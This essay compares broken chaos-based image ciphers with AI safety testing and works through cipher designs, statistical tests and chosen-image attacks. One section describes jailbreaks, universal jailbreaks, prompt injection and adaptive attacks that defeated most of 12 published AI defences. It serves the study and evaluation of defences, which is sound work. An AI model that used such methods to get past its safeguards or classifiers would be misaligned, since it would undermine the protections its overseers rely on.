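# Broken image ciphers as a precedent for attacking AI safety defences before deployment

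## Ciphers, AI safeguards and the argument from precedent

An image cipher is an encryption scheme for pictures. Since the 1990s researchers have published hundreds of them, many based on chaotic maps, which are simple repeated formulas whose output changes greatly when the starting value changes slightly. Designers usually supported a new cipher with standard statistical tests on the encrypted picture. Many ciphers passed, but other researchers then broke them, often using a few encrypted images whose originals they knew or had chosen. Such ciphers are ad hoc, meaning they were built for one purpose without a security proof or sustained testing by outside attackers.

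Developers of AI systems have a related problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra protective measures, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Somebody then has to judge, without a mathematical proof, whether those measures will hold against people who want to get round them. Designers of image ciphers have long made roughly that kind of judgement and got it wrong. How much their record should count for AI depends on details of both fields, starting with what it means to attack a cipher.

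### Keys and attackers

In the kind of encryption discussed here, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into a scrambled one (the ciphertext), and the receiver uses the same key to recover the message. For pictures, these are called the plain-image and the cipher-image. An encryption scheme has three procedures, which pick a key (normally at random), encrypt and decrypt. The scheme is correct if decrypting with the right key always returns the original message. It is easy to check that a scheme is correct, but hard to check that it keeps messages secret.

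A cipher needs a large number of possible keys to be secure, but that is far from sufficient. In their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell (2023) discuss a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another according to a secret table. There are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ such tables, too many to try one by one. The cipher is still trivial to break, because the most common letter in a long ciphertext probably stands for the most common letter in the language.

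How hard a cipher is to break depends on what the attacker has to work with. Cryptographers distinguish four attack models, in rising order of severity:

1. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has nothing but ciphertexts. Example: someone taps a line and copies the cipher-images that pass over it.
2. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also holds some plaintexts together with their ciphertexts. Example: a company encrypts its quarterly results and later publishes them, so anyone who recorded the ciphertext now has a matching pair.
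3. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can have messages of their own choice encrypted. Example: in the Second World War the British laid mines at chosen spots, knowing that the Germans would find them and report the positions in cipher.
4. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can have ciphertexts of their own choice decrypted. Example: an attacker sends altered ciphertexts to a web server and learns from its replies something about how they decrypt, a method that could expose session keys in early versions of the web protocol SSL.

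In each case the attacker aims to read another ciphertext, made under the same key, whose plaintext they do not have. The known-plaintext model is realistic, even if it can seem generous to the attacker. For example, a person who sends a holiday photograph over an encrypted link and posts it publicly the next day gives anyone who recorded the link both the plaintext and its ciphertext. Katz and Lindell therefore hold that any reasonable scheme must withstand a known-plaintext attack.

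### Kerckhoffs's principle

All four models describe the data the attacker has. They also share the assumption that the attacker knows how the cipher works, which is older than computers. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher system, one of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern reading, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

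There are strong practical reasons for the principle. A key is a short string, while an algorithm is a program thousands of times longer that an insider can leak or a stranger can reconstruct from the software. If a key gets out, its owners can pick a new one, which is far easier than replacing the algorithm. A company can also give every pair of employees the same program with different keys.

Cryptographers today go further than Kerckhoffs did and ask designers to publish. Katz and Lindell argue that good schemes are very hard to construct, so we should have much more confidence in one after experts other than its designers have studied it at length and found no weakness. On this view, the evidence for a cipher is largely that capable people who had every detail of the design tried to break it and failed, so a cipher that nobody has tried to attack lacks that evidence.

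### What counts as secure

Attackers can fail at one goal and succeed at another, so a claim of security has to name the goal. Katz and Lindell require that no attacker can compute any function of the plaintext from the ciphertext, not even whether the salary in an employment contract is above $100,000. They reject two weaker definitions that their students tend to give. The first requires only that no attacker can find the key, but a scheme that ignored its key and sent the plaintext unchanged would meet it. The second requires only that no attacker can find the whole plaintext, but a scheme that revealed nine tenths of every message would meet it, and the salary may well be in that part.

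A full definition also specifies the attacker's power, meaning which of the four attack models applies and how much computing the attacker can do. But in the textbook's words, it "never assumes anything about the adversary's strategy", because nobody can foresee which strategies people will try.

The modern minimum standard is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, and it takes the form of a game. Someone draws a random key and keeps it hidden. The attacker may have any messages encrypted under that key, and then hands over two messages of equal length. A coin toss decides which of the two to encrypt, and the attacker gets the resulting ciphertext. The attacker may go on asking for encryptions, of those same two messages if they like, and finally guesses which one it was. The cipher meets the standard if, for every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time,

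$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ is a security parameter, in practice the length of the key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. In words: with everything the game allows, the attacker does no better than tossing a coin, give or take an amount too small to matter.

If an image cipher always turns the same plain-image into the same cipher-image under a given key, an attacker can tell which of two images was encrypted. The attacker submits an all-black square and a portrait, receives the encryption of one of them, then requests the encryption of the all-black square and compares the results. This works every time, however random the cipher-image looks. A scheme that keeps no record of earlier messages must therefore add fresh randomness to each encryption to prevent this attack.

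Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a practical scheme is secure. Instead, they prove that anyone who breaks it could also break a simpler assumption, which they state exactly and which other people have spent years trying to refute. Such a proof covers only the attacks that the definition of security includes. Katz and Lindell mention encryption schemes that had sound proofs but leaked their keys once engineers put them on smart cards. An attacker could measure the card's power consumption, which the definition had left out.

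### Safeguards and jailbreaks

An AI safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop a system from giving harmful help. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards against misuse by where they act. System safeguards apply to people who already have access to the model, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.

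Most of the dispute about testing concerns system safeguards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a typical arrangement, in which developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and also filter its inputs and outputs. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for combining measures in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

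A filter of this sort is often a safety classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends screening the model's written reasoning as well, and notes that the screen can work on either text or the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Because the classifier is separate, a prompt that defeats the refusal training still has to get past it.

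A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. It might present the request as part of a role-play or encode it in an unusual alphabet. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak works for many, though the threshold is a matter of convention. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding a universal jailbreak is roughly like recovering a cipher's key rather than reading a single message, because the attacker does the work once and reuses the result. A prompt injection is a different attack, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to turn the model against its user.

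The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the defence fails. The two versions can give very different results. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of a hundred requests and succeeds once per request, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Any attack success rate also depends on the attacker. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks made without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the defence being tested.

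*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example of a static test, from an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. The test gives a model harmful requests, first unmodified and then rewritten using only jailbreak techniques already in circulation. Each attack is a single message, so the model's answers cannot affect what comes next. Such a test is repeatable and allows a fair comparison between models. Maple and colleagues also state that a model's good behaviour on unmodified requests does not establish its safety under deliberate attack.

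Researchers draw the line between static and adaptive attacks differently. Timm and colleagues, who say "dynamic" instead of "adaptive", classify attacks by whether they use feedback from the target. An attack is static if a language model rewrites a prompt once without seeing any response, or if someone fixed the follow-up message in advance. It is dynamic if a program queries the target repeatedly and changes the prompt according to the replies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, emphasise the defence's design. Their adaptive attacker changes strategy to counter that design and devotes considerable resources to doing so. If an expert reads how a filter works and writes one prompt to exploit it, the attack would be adaptive by this description but static by Timm and colleagues'. Here, "adaptive" covers attacks that meet either description.

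An adaptive attacker is much like a chosen-plaintext attacker, who picks inputs, observes the outputs and uses them to choose the next inputs. Testing a defence with a fixed list of prompts doesn't account for this ability to adapt.

### The argument in premises

The argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. Designers judged image ciphers by tests that did not model an attacker.
2. Other researchers cheaply broke many of the ciphers that had passed.
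3. Developers judge many AI defences in a similar way.
4. So an AI defence without a proof should face determined attack before anyone relies on it.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical, so published papers can confirm or refute them. Chen, Chen and Zhou (2019), in *Universal chosen-ciphertext attack for a family of image encryption schemes*, support both. They describe statistical measures of the cipher-image as the usual way of assessing these schemes and say that attackers have cracked many that passed. They also found about 170 publications on the security of image ciphers by searching titles for words such as "attack" and "breaking". That figure counts papers, not broken ciphers, and doesn't show how many ciphers nobody has tried to break. Designers did offer a few of the scores as evidence of resistance to particular attacks, so premise 1 holds only if no test put someone in one of the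 four attack positions to see what they could recover. "Cheaply", in premise 2, has to be shown for each attack by the number of images and the computing time it needed.

Premise 3 combines a historical claim with an analogy. There is good evidence for the historical claim, which is that developers have relied on static tests. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The 12 were chosen to cover a range of techniques, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail. Nasr and colleagues also draw the link to cryptography, citing Kerckhoffs for the assumption that the attacker knows the design, but they refer to cryptography in general, not to image ciphers.

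The comparison depends on what "similar" means. The AI tests are better than the cipher tests in one respect, because a list of old jailbreaks contains attacks, unlike a chart of pixel values. But neither kind of test gives anyone the chance to study the defence and respond to it. Some people who run static tests are also careful about what a pass shows. Timm and colleagues say that meeting their standard does not guarantee a secure model, only that failing it shows a lack of up-to-date protection. Premise 3 therefore applies to developers who treat a low score on a fixed list as evidence that a defence will hold, and how many do so is an empirical question.

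Line 4, the conclusion, rests on an analogy between fixed ciphers and language models, which differ in ways that could weaken or strengthen the lesson. It is also a recommendation, and history alone can't justify it. That requires weighing the drawbacks of delaying a release while people attack it against the harm of relying on a defence that then fails. Someone could accept all the claims about image ciphers and still reject line 4, either because the two cases are too different or because the drawbacks of delay are too great. The argument is about how much a passed test is worth when nobody who wanted the defence to fail has seriously tried to break it, not about whether any particular defence will break.

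## 1989 to 2004: image ciphers built from chaotic maps, and the tests they passed

### Why designers wanted special ciphers for pictures

Papers that propose an image cipher usually begin by arguing that standard ciphers are unsuitable for images. In the 1990s the standard was DES, an American government cipher that encrypts eight bytes at a time; its successor, AES, encrypts sixteen. Chen, Mao and Chui (2004) argued in *A symmetric image encryption scheme based on 3D chaotic cat maps* that image files are too large, and their neighbouring pixels too alike, for DES and similar ciphers to be practical, especially online. Twenty years later, *Privacy-Preserving for Images in Satellite Communications* (2024), a review of chaos-based encryption, listed much the same features of images. The argument combines a claim about speed with a claim about security, and the two need separate answers.

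Fridrich stated in *Method for encrypting and decrypting data using chaotic maps*, a patent on an early chaotic image cipher, that software versions of DES and of the public-key cipher RSA were too slow for large files. *Cryptanalyzing an image encryption algorithm based on scrambling and Veginere cipher* (2014) says that encrypting a grey-scale image of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes more than 100,000 runs of 3DES, which applies DES three times. This is correct, since the image has 1,048,576 bytes and each run encrypts eight. But a cipher that changes pixels one at a time takes over a million steps to go through the same image once, so the number of runs doesn't show which cipher is faster.

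Fridrich's report *Secure image ciphering based on chaos* gives the cipher's speed as one megabit per second on a Pentium computer, or about two seconds for a grey-scale image of 512 by 512 pixels. It compares this speed with that of public-key ciphers, which engineers normally use only to exchange a short key that a faster cipher then uses. A comparison with one of those faster ciphers, such as DES, would have been more informative.

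*An Adaptive Image Encryption Scheme Guided by Fuzzy Models* (2022) criticises the security of AES, a standard cipher, for images. It says AES can leave parts of an image, such as the background, unchanged, so that a viewer recognises the whole picture at a glance.

Something like this can happen, but only if someone uses AES badly. If a program encrypts each block on its own (electronic codebook mode, or ECB), equal blocks give equal outputs. A uniform sky then becomes a uniform texture, and its outline survives. Cipher block chaining (CBC) avoids this by mixing each block with the previous encrypted block:

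$$C_i = E_k(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th block of the picture, $E_k$ is the block cipher under key $k$, $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR, and $C_0$ is a fresh random block. Two identical patches of sky now almost always enter the cipher as different blocks.

Fridrich knew about this remedy. The patent includes a version of the chaotic cipher for arbitrary files, which uses CBC to stop identical blocks from encrypting identically. It describes chaining as suitable for any block cipher, so users of DES and AES could use it too. A cipher that meets the chosen-plaintext standard protects repetitive data as well as any other kind, so redundancy was never a good security reason to replace a standard cipher. Speed was a fair reason to look for an alternative, at least on 1990s hardware, but a faster cipher still needed its own evidence of security.

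### Why chaos looked suitable

The best-known chaotic map is the logistic map,

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n),$$

where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $r$ is usually close to 4. With $r = 4$ and a starting value of 0.4, the next values are 0.96, 0.1536 and 0.5200. If two starting values differ by a millionth, the sequences look the same at first. But the gap between them roughly doubles at each step on average, so after about twenty steps they no longer resemble each other. Anyone with the exact starting value can reproduce the sequence, while a slightly wrong value soon gives a different one. That sounds a lot like a key.

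Chen, Mao and Chui compared ciphers with chaotic maps. A cipher is sensitive to its key, just as a chaotic map is sensitive to its starting values and parameters. A cipher mixes data through repeated rounds, just as a chaotic map spreads a small region over the whole space through repeated steps. They also noted that ciphers work on finite sets, whereas mathematicians define chaos on the real numbers.

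Repeatedly applying a map that only rearranges a finite number of pixels must eventually return them all to where they started. In *Symmetric Ciphers Based on 2d Chaotic Maps* (1998), Fridrich acknowledged that a map on a grid of pixels "is a permutation and thus cannot be chaotic", but added that it shares certain properties with the continuous map as long as the number of iterations stays small.

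In the report, Fridrich made the much bolder claim that the basic properties of chaotic maps, such as mixing and sensitivity, "guarantee" the security of the cipher. They don't, because security depends on what an attacker can work out, and sensitivity only describes what happens to nearby points. Anyone who knows $r$ and learns a single value of the logistic map to full precision can compute every later value, however erratic the sequence looks.

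### The early ciphers

*An image encryption scheme based on three-dimensional Brownian motion and chaotic system* credits Matthews with the first chaos-based encryption algorithm, in 1989. Pichler and Scharinger later brought the idea to images. Fridrich's patent cites their 1994 conference paper on the underlying mathematics, and VisionBib's *Encryption based on Chaos, Chaotic Process*, a bibliography, lists Scharinger's 1998 paper on fast image encryption. They moved the pixels of an image with a version of the baker map, which imitates a baker kneading dough. Cut a square down the middle, squash each half to half its height while stretching it to the full width, and put the right half on top of the left. On a square with sides of length 1, the formula is

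$$B(x,y) = \begin{cases} (2x,\; y/2) & \text{if } x < \tfrac12 \\ (2x-1,\; y/2+\tfrac12) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Fridrich made this into a cipher with a key by cutting an image $N$ pixels wide into vertical strips of widths $n_1, \dots, n_k$, which add up to $N$. The widths are the main part of the key. For an image 256 pixels wide, there are about $10^{63}$ possible choices of widths, according to the patent.

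Moving pixels does not change their values, so a mostly dark picture stays mostly dark. Fridrich thought this could help an eavesdropper, so the cipher also shifts each grey level by an amount that depends on the pixel's position. In the patent's example, it adds the product of the pixel's row and column numbers, modulo the number of grey levels. After one pass over a 472-by-472-pixel photograph, the grey levels were almost equally common, though some patterns remained. After nine passes, the image looked random.

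Fridrich also considered an attacker who can have images encrypted. The attacker could submit two images that differ in one pixel and compare the results to see where that pixel went. Repeating this for every pixel could reveal the whole permutation, and from it the key. To prevent this, Fridrich made each new grey level depend on neighbouring pixels too, so that a single change spreads with every pass.

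Fridrich's patent describes one chosen-plaintext attack and a fix for it, so the criticism that designers' tests did not model an attacker is not entirely fair to Fridrich. But the patent covers only that one attack, and other researchers later recovered the permutation by a different method.

In *Security Analysis of A Chaos-based Image Encryption Algorithm* (2005), Lian, Sun and Wang described Fridrich's design as two steps repeated several times. The permutation step moves the pixels with a chaotic map, and the diffusion step changes their values one by one. They complained that Fridrich had not explained which map to choose or how many rounds to use, so they ran tests. For the baker-map keys they tried, a slight change of key altered only 10 to 12% of the pixels after six rounds of permutation, which suggests that someone with a nearly correct key could undo much of the shuffling. They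 recommended more than twelve rounds, whereas Fridrich's patent had set the minimum for safe encryption at five.

The cat map did much better in the same test, with over 99% of pixels changed. In its simplest form, it sends the pixel at $(x, y)$ to $(x + y,\; x + 2y)$ modulo $N$. On a large enough image, two pixels that start side by side in a row are 34 columns and 55 rows apart after five steps. Chen, Mao and Chui extended this map to three dimensions to shuffle the pixels, and used another chaotic map to hide the relationship between plain-image and cipher-image. Designers also continued to promote speed. *A novel fast image encryption scheme based on 3D chaotic baker maps* reports that a three-dimensional baker map ran two to three times faster than the two-dimensional one.

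Permutation followed by diffusion became the usual structure. Li, Zhang and Xie (2019), in *When an attacker meets a cipher-image in 2018*, describe a large number of schemes since 1998 that follow it. In many of these schemes, the chaotic map only supplies pseudo-random numbers that control ordinary operations such as addition. Li, Zhang and Xie also found about 1,000 publication records on image encryption for 2018 alone, twenty years after Fridrich's paper.

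### A toy cipher with four pixels

An image of four pixels is enough to show the structure. The 2019 study by Chen and colleagues gives the general form of a single round, which for 8-bit pixels (whole numbers from 0 to 255) is

$$C(i) = M(w(i)) + K(i) \bmod 256.$$

$M$ is the plain-image and $C$ the cipher-image, both written as lists of pixels. The permutation $w$ gives which plain-image pixel goes in each position of the cipher-image. $K$ is a secret mask, and "mod 256" means subtracting 256 whenever the sum is 256 or more. An example is $M = (10, 200, 30, 40)$, $w = (3, 1, 4, 2)$ and $K = (77, 5, 250, 130)$.

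| Position $i$ | $w(i)$ | $M(w(i))$ | $K(i)$ | Sum | $C(i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 77 | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 250 | 290 | 34 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 130 | 330 | 74 |

The cipher-image is $(107, 15, 34, 74)$. A receiver who has $w$ and $K$ subtracts the mask and puts the pixels back.

In a real scheme, the sender and receiver would share only the starting value and $r$, and generate the rest. The logistic map above happens to give the toy example's permutation. Its first four values, counting the starting value, are 0.4, 0.96, 0.1536 and 0.5200. From smallest to largest, these are the third, first, fourth and second values, so $w = (3, 1, 4, 2)$.

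A designer could make the mask by running the map further, multiplying each value by 256 and dropping the fraction. The next four values are 0.9984, 0.0064, 0.0255 and 0.0993, which give a mask of $(255, 1, 6, 25)$. The toy uses hand-picked numbers instead, partly because this mask has a visible pattern. When a value of the logistic map is near zero, the next is about four times as large. Designers can hide such patterns by skipping values or using later digits. Chen and colleagues recount that researchers eventually judged the logistic and cat maps insecure and replaced them with more complicated ones.

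With a fixed key, this procedure gives the same $w$ and $K$ for every image. In a patent, Fridrich warned against such reuse in a version of the cipher that only adds a mask, and required a new mask for each additional image.

The toy also fails to spread changes. If the third plain pixel goes from 30 to 31, the first cipher pixel goes from 107 to 108 and the other three stay as they were. An attacker who can request both encryptions sees immediately where the pixel went, just as Fridrich feared. Many designers therefore added the previous cipher pixel:

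$$C(i) = M(w(i)) + K(i) + C(i-1) \bmod 256.$$

With $C(0) = 0$, the cipher-image becomes $(107, 122, 156, 230)$. The same change to the third plain pixel makes it $(108, 123, 157, 231)$, so all four pixels differ. The improvement depends on where the permutation puts the changed pixel. The second plain pixel is placed last, so changing it still affects only one cipher pixel. Further rounds with a suitable permutation can move such a pixel forward, so that changing it affects more cipher pixels.

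### Tests on a single cipher-image

Designers supported these ciphers with a fairly standard set of statistical tests, of which three need only the cipher-image. The histogram shows how often each grey level occurs. In a random 8-bit image all 256 levels are equally likely, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels should have about 256 pixels at each level, usually give or take 32. Designers often just printed the chart, but a chi-squared statistic turns it into a number:

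$$\chi^2 = \sum_{v=0}^{255} \frac{(o_v - e)^2}{e}$$

Here $o_v$ is the number of pixels with value $v$, and $e$ is the total number of pixels divided by 256. For random images, the statistic averages 255. Designers took a flat histogram to show that an attacker could not exploit common grey levels the way a codebreaker exploits common letters.

Entropy summarises the same counts in a different way. If $p_v$ is the share of pixels with value $v$, then

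$$H = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p_v \log_2 p_v,$$

which is at most 8 bits per pixel. A random image of 256 by 256 pixels scores about 7.997, because chance makes the counts slightly uneven. Wu, Noonan and Agaian (2011), in *Shannon Entropy based Randomness Measurement and Test for Image Encryption*, describe entropy as the common measure of encryption quality, but object that it ignores how random each small part of the image is. For example, an image made of 256 equal stripes, one for each grey level from black to white, scores a perfect 8.

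The correlation test deals with position. The designer picks $n$ pairs of neighbouring pixels, with values $x_j$ and $y_j$, and calculates

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})(y_j - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_j (y_j - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. Papers usually report this separately for horizontal, vertical and diagonal neighbours. A photograph typically scores close to 1, and a random image close to 0. There is a sensible reason for the test: *Cryptographic requirements for chaotic secure communications* warns that attackers could exploit any correlation between pixels that survives encryption. But a low score only rules out one simple kind of relationship, between the values of adjacent pixels in the same cipher-image. An attacker with matching plain-images can look for relationships between the two images instead.

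### NPCR and UACI

The other two tests compare two images. NPCR is the share of positions at which the pixels differ, and UACI is the average size of the difference, as a share of the largest possible one. For images $A$ and $B$ with $n$ pixels each,

$$\mathrm{NPCR} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(i), \qquad \mathrm{UACI} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A(i) - B(i)|}{255},$$

where $D(i)$ is 1 if $A(i) \neq B(i)$ and 0 otherwise. Fridrich's software already had a "compare" program that calculated the share of differing pixels between two image files. Two independent random pixels match with probability 1/256, so the expected NPCR is 255/256, or 99.61%. Stanek (2018), in *Insufficient properties of image encryption algorithms*, gives the expected UACI for two random images as about 33.46%. A higher score is not necessarily better, since two images that differ by exactly 1 at every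 pixel have an NPCR of 100%.

The meaning of the scores depends on which two images the designer compares. In the differential use, the designer measures how far a small change spreads by changing one pixel of a plain-image, encrypting both versions under the same key and comparing the two cipher-images. Some papers instead compare a plain-image with its own cipher-image, which shows only that encryption changed the picture. The 33.46% target is wrong for that comparison. Stanek points out that an all-black image compared with random noise has a UACI of 50%, and in his trials two standard photographs scored about 28% against their cipher-images.

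The toy cipher shows how much the two uses can differ. In the right-hand column, the third plain pixel changes from 30 to 31.

| Cipher | Plain-image against its cipher-image | Two cipher-images, one plain pixel changed |
|---|---|---|
| Toy cipher | NPCR 100%, UACI 31.4% | NPCR 25%, UACI 0.1% |
| Toy cipher with previous pixel added | NPCR 100%, UACI 48.1% | NPCR 100%, UACI 0.4% |

Four pixels are far too few for a real test, but the pattern would be the same at full size. Almost any mask makes a picture differ from its original, so the looser comparison would not show that the basic toy cipher does not spread changes at all.

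Diaconu and Dascalescu call NPCR and UACI the two most common indicators of an image cipher's strength against differential attacks. They add that it was unclear how the scores related to security until Wu and others calculated the averages and variances expected of ideally encrypted images. That gave designers a precise target. The reasoning was that if changing one pixel alters the whole cipher-image as much as replacing it with random noise would, an attacker who compares the cipher-images from before and after the change should learn nothing useful.

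This reasoning fails because a large change can still be predictable. Suppose the toy cipher with the previous pixel added runs for a second round. The same small change to the third plain pixel now raises the four cipher pixels by 1, 2, 3 and 4, modulo 256. In a full-size image, if the changed pixel lands first, the differences count up to 255, return to 0 and start again. The two cipher images then match at one position in 256, which gives an NPCR of 99.61%, exactly the value for random images. If the cipher image's grey levels are evenly spread, UACI is also close to the ideal 33.46%. Despite these scores, anyone who knows the design could work out every difference without the key.

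## 2002 to 2019: how known and chosen images broke them

### Two images break the toy cipher

An attacker can break the basic toy cipher, with its permutation $w = (3, 1, 4, 2)$ and mask $K = (77, 5, 250, 130)$, using two chosen images.

The attacker, who knows neither $w$ nor $K$, first submits an all-zero image. Shuffling zeros has no effect, and adding the mask $K$ to zeros gives $K$, so the cipher-image (77, 5, 250, 130) is $K$. The attacker then submits (1, 2, 3, 4), in which each pixel's value is its position. The result is (80, 6, 254, 132), and subtracting $K$ leaves (3, 1, 4, 2), which is $w$.

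The attacker can now read somebody else's picture with simple arithmetic. Subtracting the mask modulo 256 from the earlier example's cipher-image, (107, 15, 34, 74), gives (30, 10, 40, 200). According to $w$, these values belong in positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the picture was (10, 200, 30, 40).

The version that adds the previous cipher pixel is no harder to break. Adding that pixel spreads changes and raises the NPCR score, but it involves no secret, so an attacker who sees the whole cipher-image can undo it by subtracting from each pixel the one before it. Under this version the all-zero image becomes (77, 82, 76, 206), and subtracting modulo 256 again gives 77, 5, 250 and 130.

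### Full-size pictures

A real picture has more pixels than grey levels, so a single image can't give every pixel its own label. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, but an 8-bit pixel has only 256 possible values. The attacker therefore writes each pixel's position number in base 256, which takes three digits, and puts one digit in each of three images. Pixel number 100,000, for example, has the digits 1, 134 and 160, because $1 \times 65{,}536 + 134 \times 256 + 160 = 100{,}000$. No other pixel has the same three values. After subtracting the mask, the attacker can use the three values at each position of the cipher-images to identify the pixel that was moved there.

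So the full-size toy cipher falls to four chosen images, one to find the mask and three to find the permutation. For $n$ pixels with $G$ grey levels, the number of labelled images is

$$\lceil \log_G n \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. It grows very slowly. Three labelled images would still be enough for a picture of 16 million pixels, and it makes no difference how the designer generated the permutation.

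An attacker who can't choose the images can use ordinary photographs instead. Suppose a cipher only moves pixels, and a known photograph has a single pixel of value 251. The attacker finds the value 251 in the cipher-image and knows where that pixel went. When several pixels share a value, each has several possible destinations, which further photographs gradually narrow down. If the cipher also adds a fixed mask, the attacker first removes it by subtracting one cipher-image from another, which requires one extra photograph.

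Li and Lo (2009), in *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, turned this into a fast procedure and tested it on a cipher that shuffles the individual bits of a 256 by 256 image. Because a bit has only two values, the attack should in theory need about 20 known images. With 20, they recovered only 35.8% of a test picture's pixels exactly, but they recovered most of its visual content, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are alike and many of the wrong values were nearly right. Li and Lo also calculated that generating this cipher's permutations took much more computation than DES, the standard cipher that designers had called too slow for images.

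### The same mask every time

These attacks work because the cipher uses the same mask and permutation for every image, so what an attacker learns from one image applies to the next. Changing the key each time to get a fresh random mask would stop the attack, but the sender and receiver would then have to agree on a new secret for every image. Established ciphers that work by adding a mask avoid this problem by combining the key with a fresh number that need not be secret, which gives a new mask for each message. A designer who claims that a cipher resists known-plaintext or chosen-plaintext attacks is also claiming that one key can safely protect many images, because those attacks assume that the key is reused.

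The attacker can use $w$ and $K$ to decrypt any image of the same size without finding the starting value and parameter that make up the secret key. Cryptographers call such a substitute an equivalent key.

A long key doesn't protect a cipher if an attacker can recover an equivalent key. Tong and Cui's 2007 cipher uses a key made of two numbers between −1 and 1, each with 14 decimal places. That allows about $4 \times 10^{28}$ keys, and someone testing a billion a second would need over a trillion years to try them all. But Li, Li and colleagues (2007) recovered an equivalent key from three chosen images in *Cryptanalysis of an Image Encryption Scheme Based on a Compound Chaotic Sequence*.

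The number of possible keys can also be misleading because some keys are useless. If the two starting values in Tong and Cui's cipher are 1 and −1, the maps never leave those values and the mask is all zeros, so the "encrypted" picture is the original moved sideways by one pixel. *On the security defects of an image encryption scheme* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2009) examined a cipher by Pareek and others with an 80-bit key, and found that about 5.6 million settings of six of the ten key bytes stop the main chaotic map from working. These are too small a share of the $2^{48}$ possible settings of those bytes to help anyone guess the key, but a user who drew one of them could not encrypt anything.

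### Ciphers that designers said were safe

Tong and Cui claimed that their cipher withstood chosen-plaintext attacks. It XORs each pixel with a mask value, rotates every row by its own secret distance, and then does the same to every column. Li and colleagues first XORed two cipher-images, which removes the mask, because $(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$, and leaves only the rotations.

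The attackers had chosen the first two images so that their XOR was black along the top row and white everywhere else. Rotating a row of identical pixels changes nothing, so the row rotations had no visible effect. Each column contained one black pixel, whose new position showed how far that column had rotated. A third image, paired with the first, revealed the row rotations in the same way. The attackers then used XOR to recover the mask from one of the images they already had.

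Tong and Cui had also reported that their chaotic sequence passed four randomness tests from an American government standard. Li and colleagues repeated the tests with the same key, and the sequence passed only one. On one test it scored 799, when the upper limit was about 46. Known- and chosen-plaintext attacks on image ciphers were in print by 2002. In 2004, three years before this cipher appeared, some of Li's team had posted a general attack on ciphers that only move pixels.

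Zhu's 2012 cipher looks much more formidable because it draws its mask from a "hyperchaotic" system of four equations and puts each pixel through two rounds of mixed XOR and addition. Zhu claimed that it resisted known- and chosen-plaintext attacks. But *Breaking a novel image encryption scheme based on improved hyperchaotic sequences* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2012) showed that, given one known image and its cipher-image, the last two mask values determine all the others. The attacker therefore has to guess two values instead of 262,144. These have 65,536 possible combinations, half of them redundant. The attacker tests each one by working backwards through the image and checking whether the result is consistent at the other end.

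Li and colleagues tried this with one 512 by 512 photograph and 100 random keys. The check left a single candidate for 5% of the keys, and fewer than six for over 70%. For Zhu's example key, even a wrong candidate correctly decrypted about 60% of the pixels in another picture. A second known image almost always leaves only one candidate, and reduces the work to about four million simple steps, which any laptop can do in moments.

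Lin and others designed a cipher for small computers such as those on drones. They wrote that it "can resist known attacks", including known-plaintext and differential ones. To save computing time, it generates only 400 chaotic numbers, whatever the size of the image, and uses the same numbers for the mask, the row order and the column order. In *Cryptanalysis of a Chaos-Based Fast Image Encryption Algorithm for Embedded Systems*, El Hanouti, El Fadili and Zenkouar (2019) broke it with two chosen images.

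They then reduced this to one image of 3 by 400 pixels. One row is all black and reveals the 400 mask values, and the other two rows give each column a label. For pictures more than 400 pixels wide or high, this smaller attack also requires the cipher's sorting routine to keep equal numbers in their original order.

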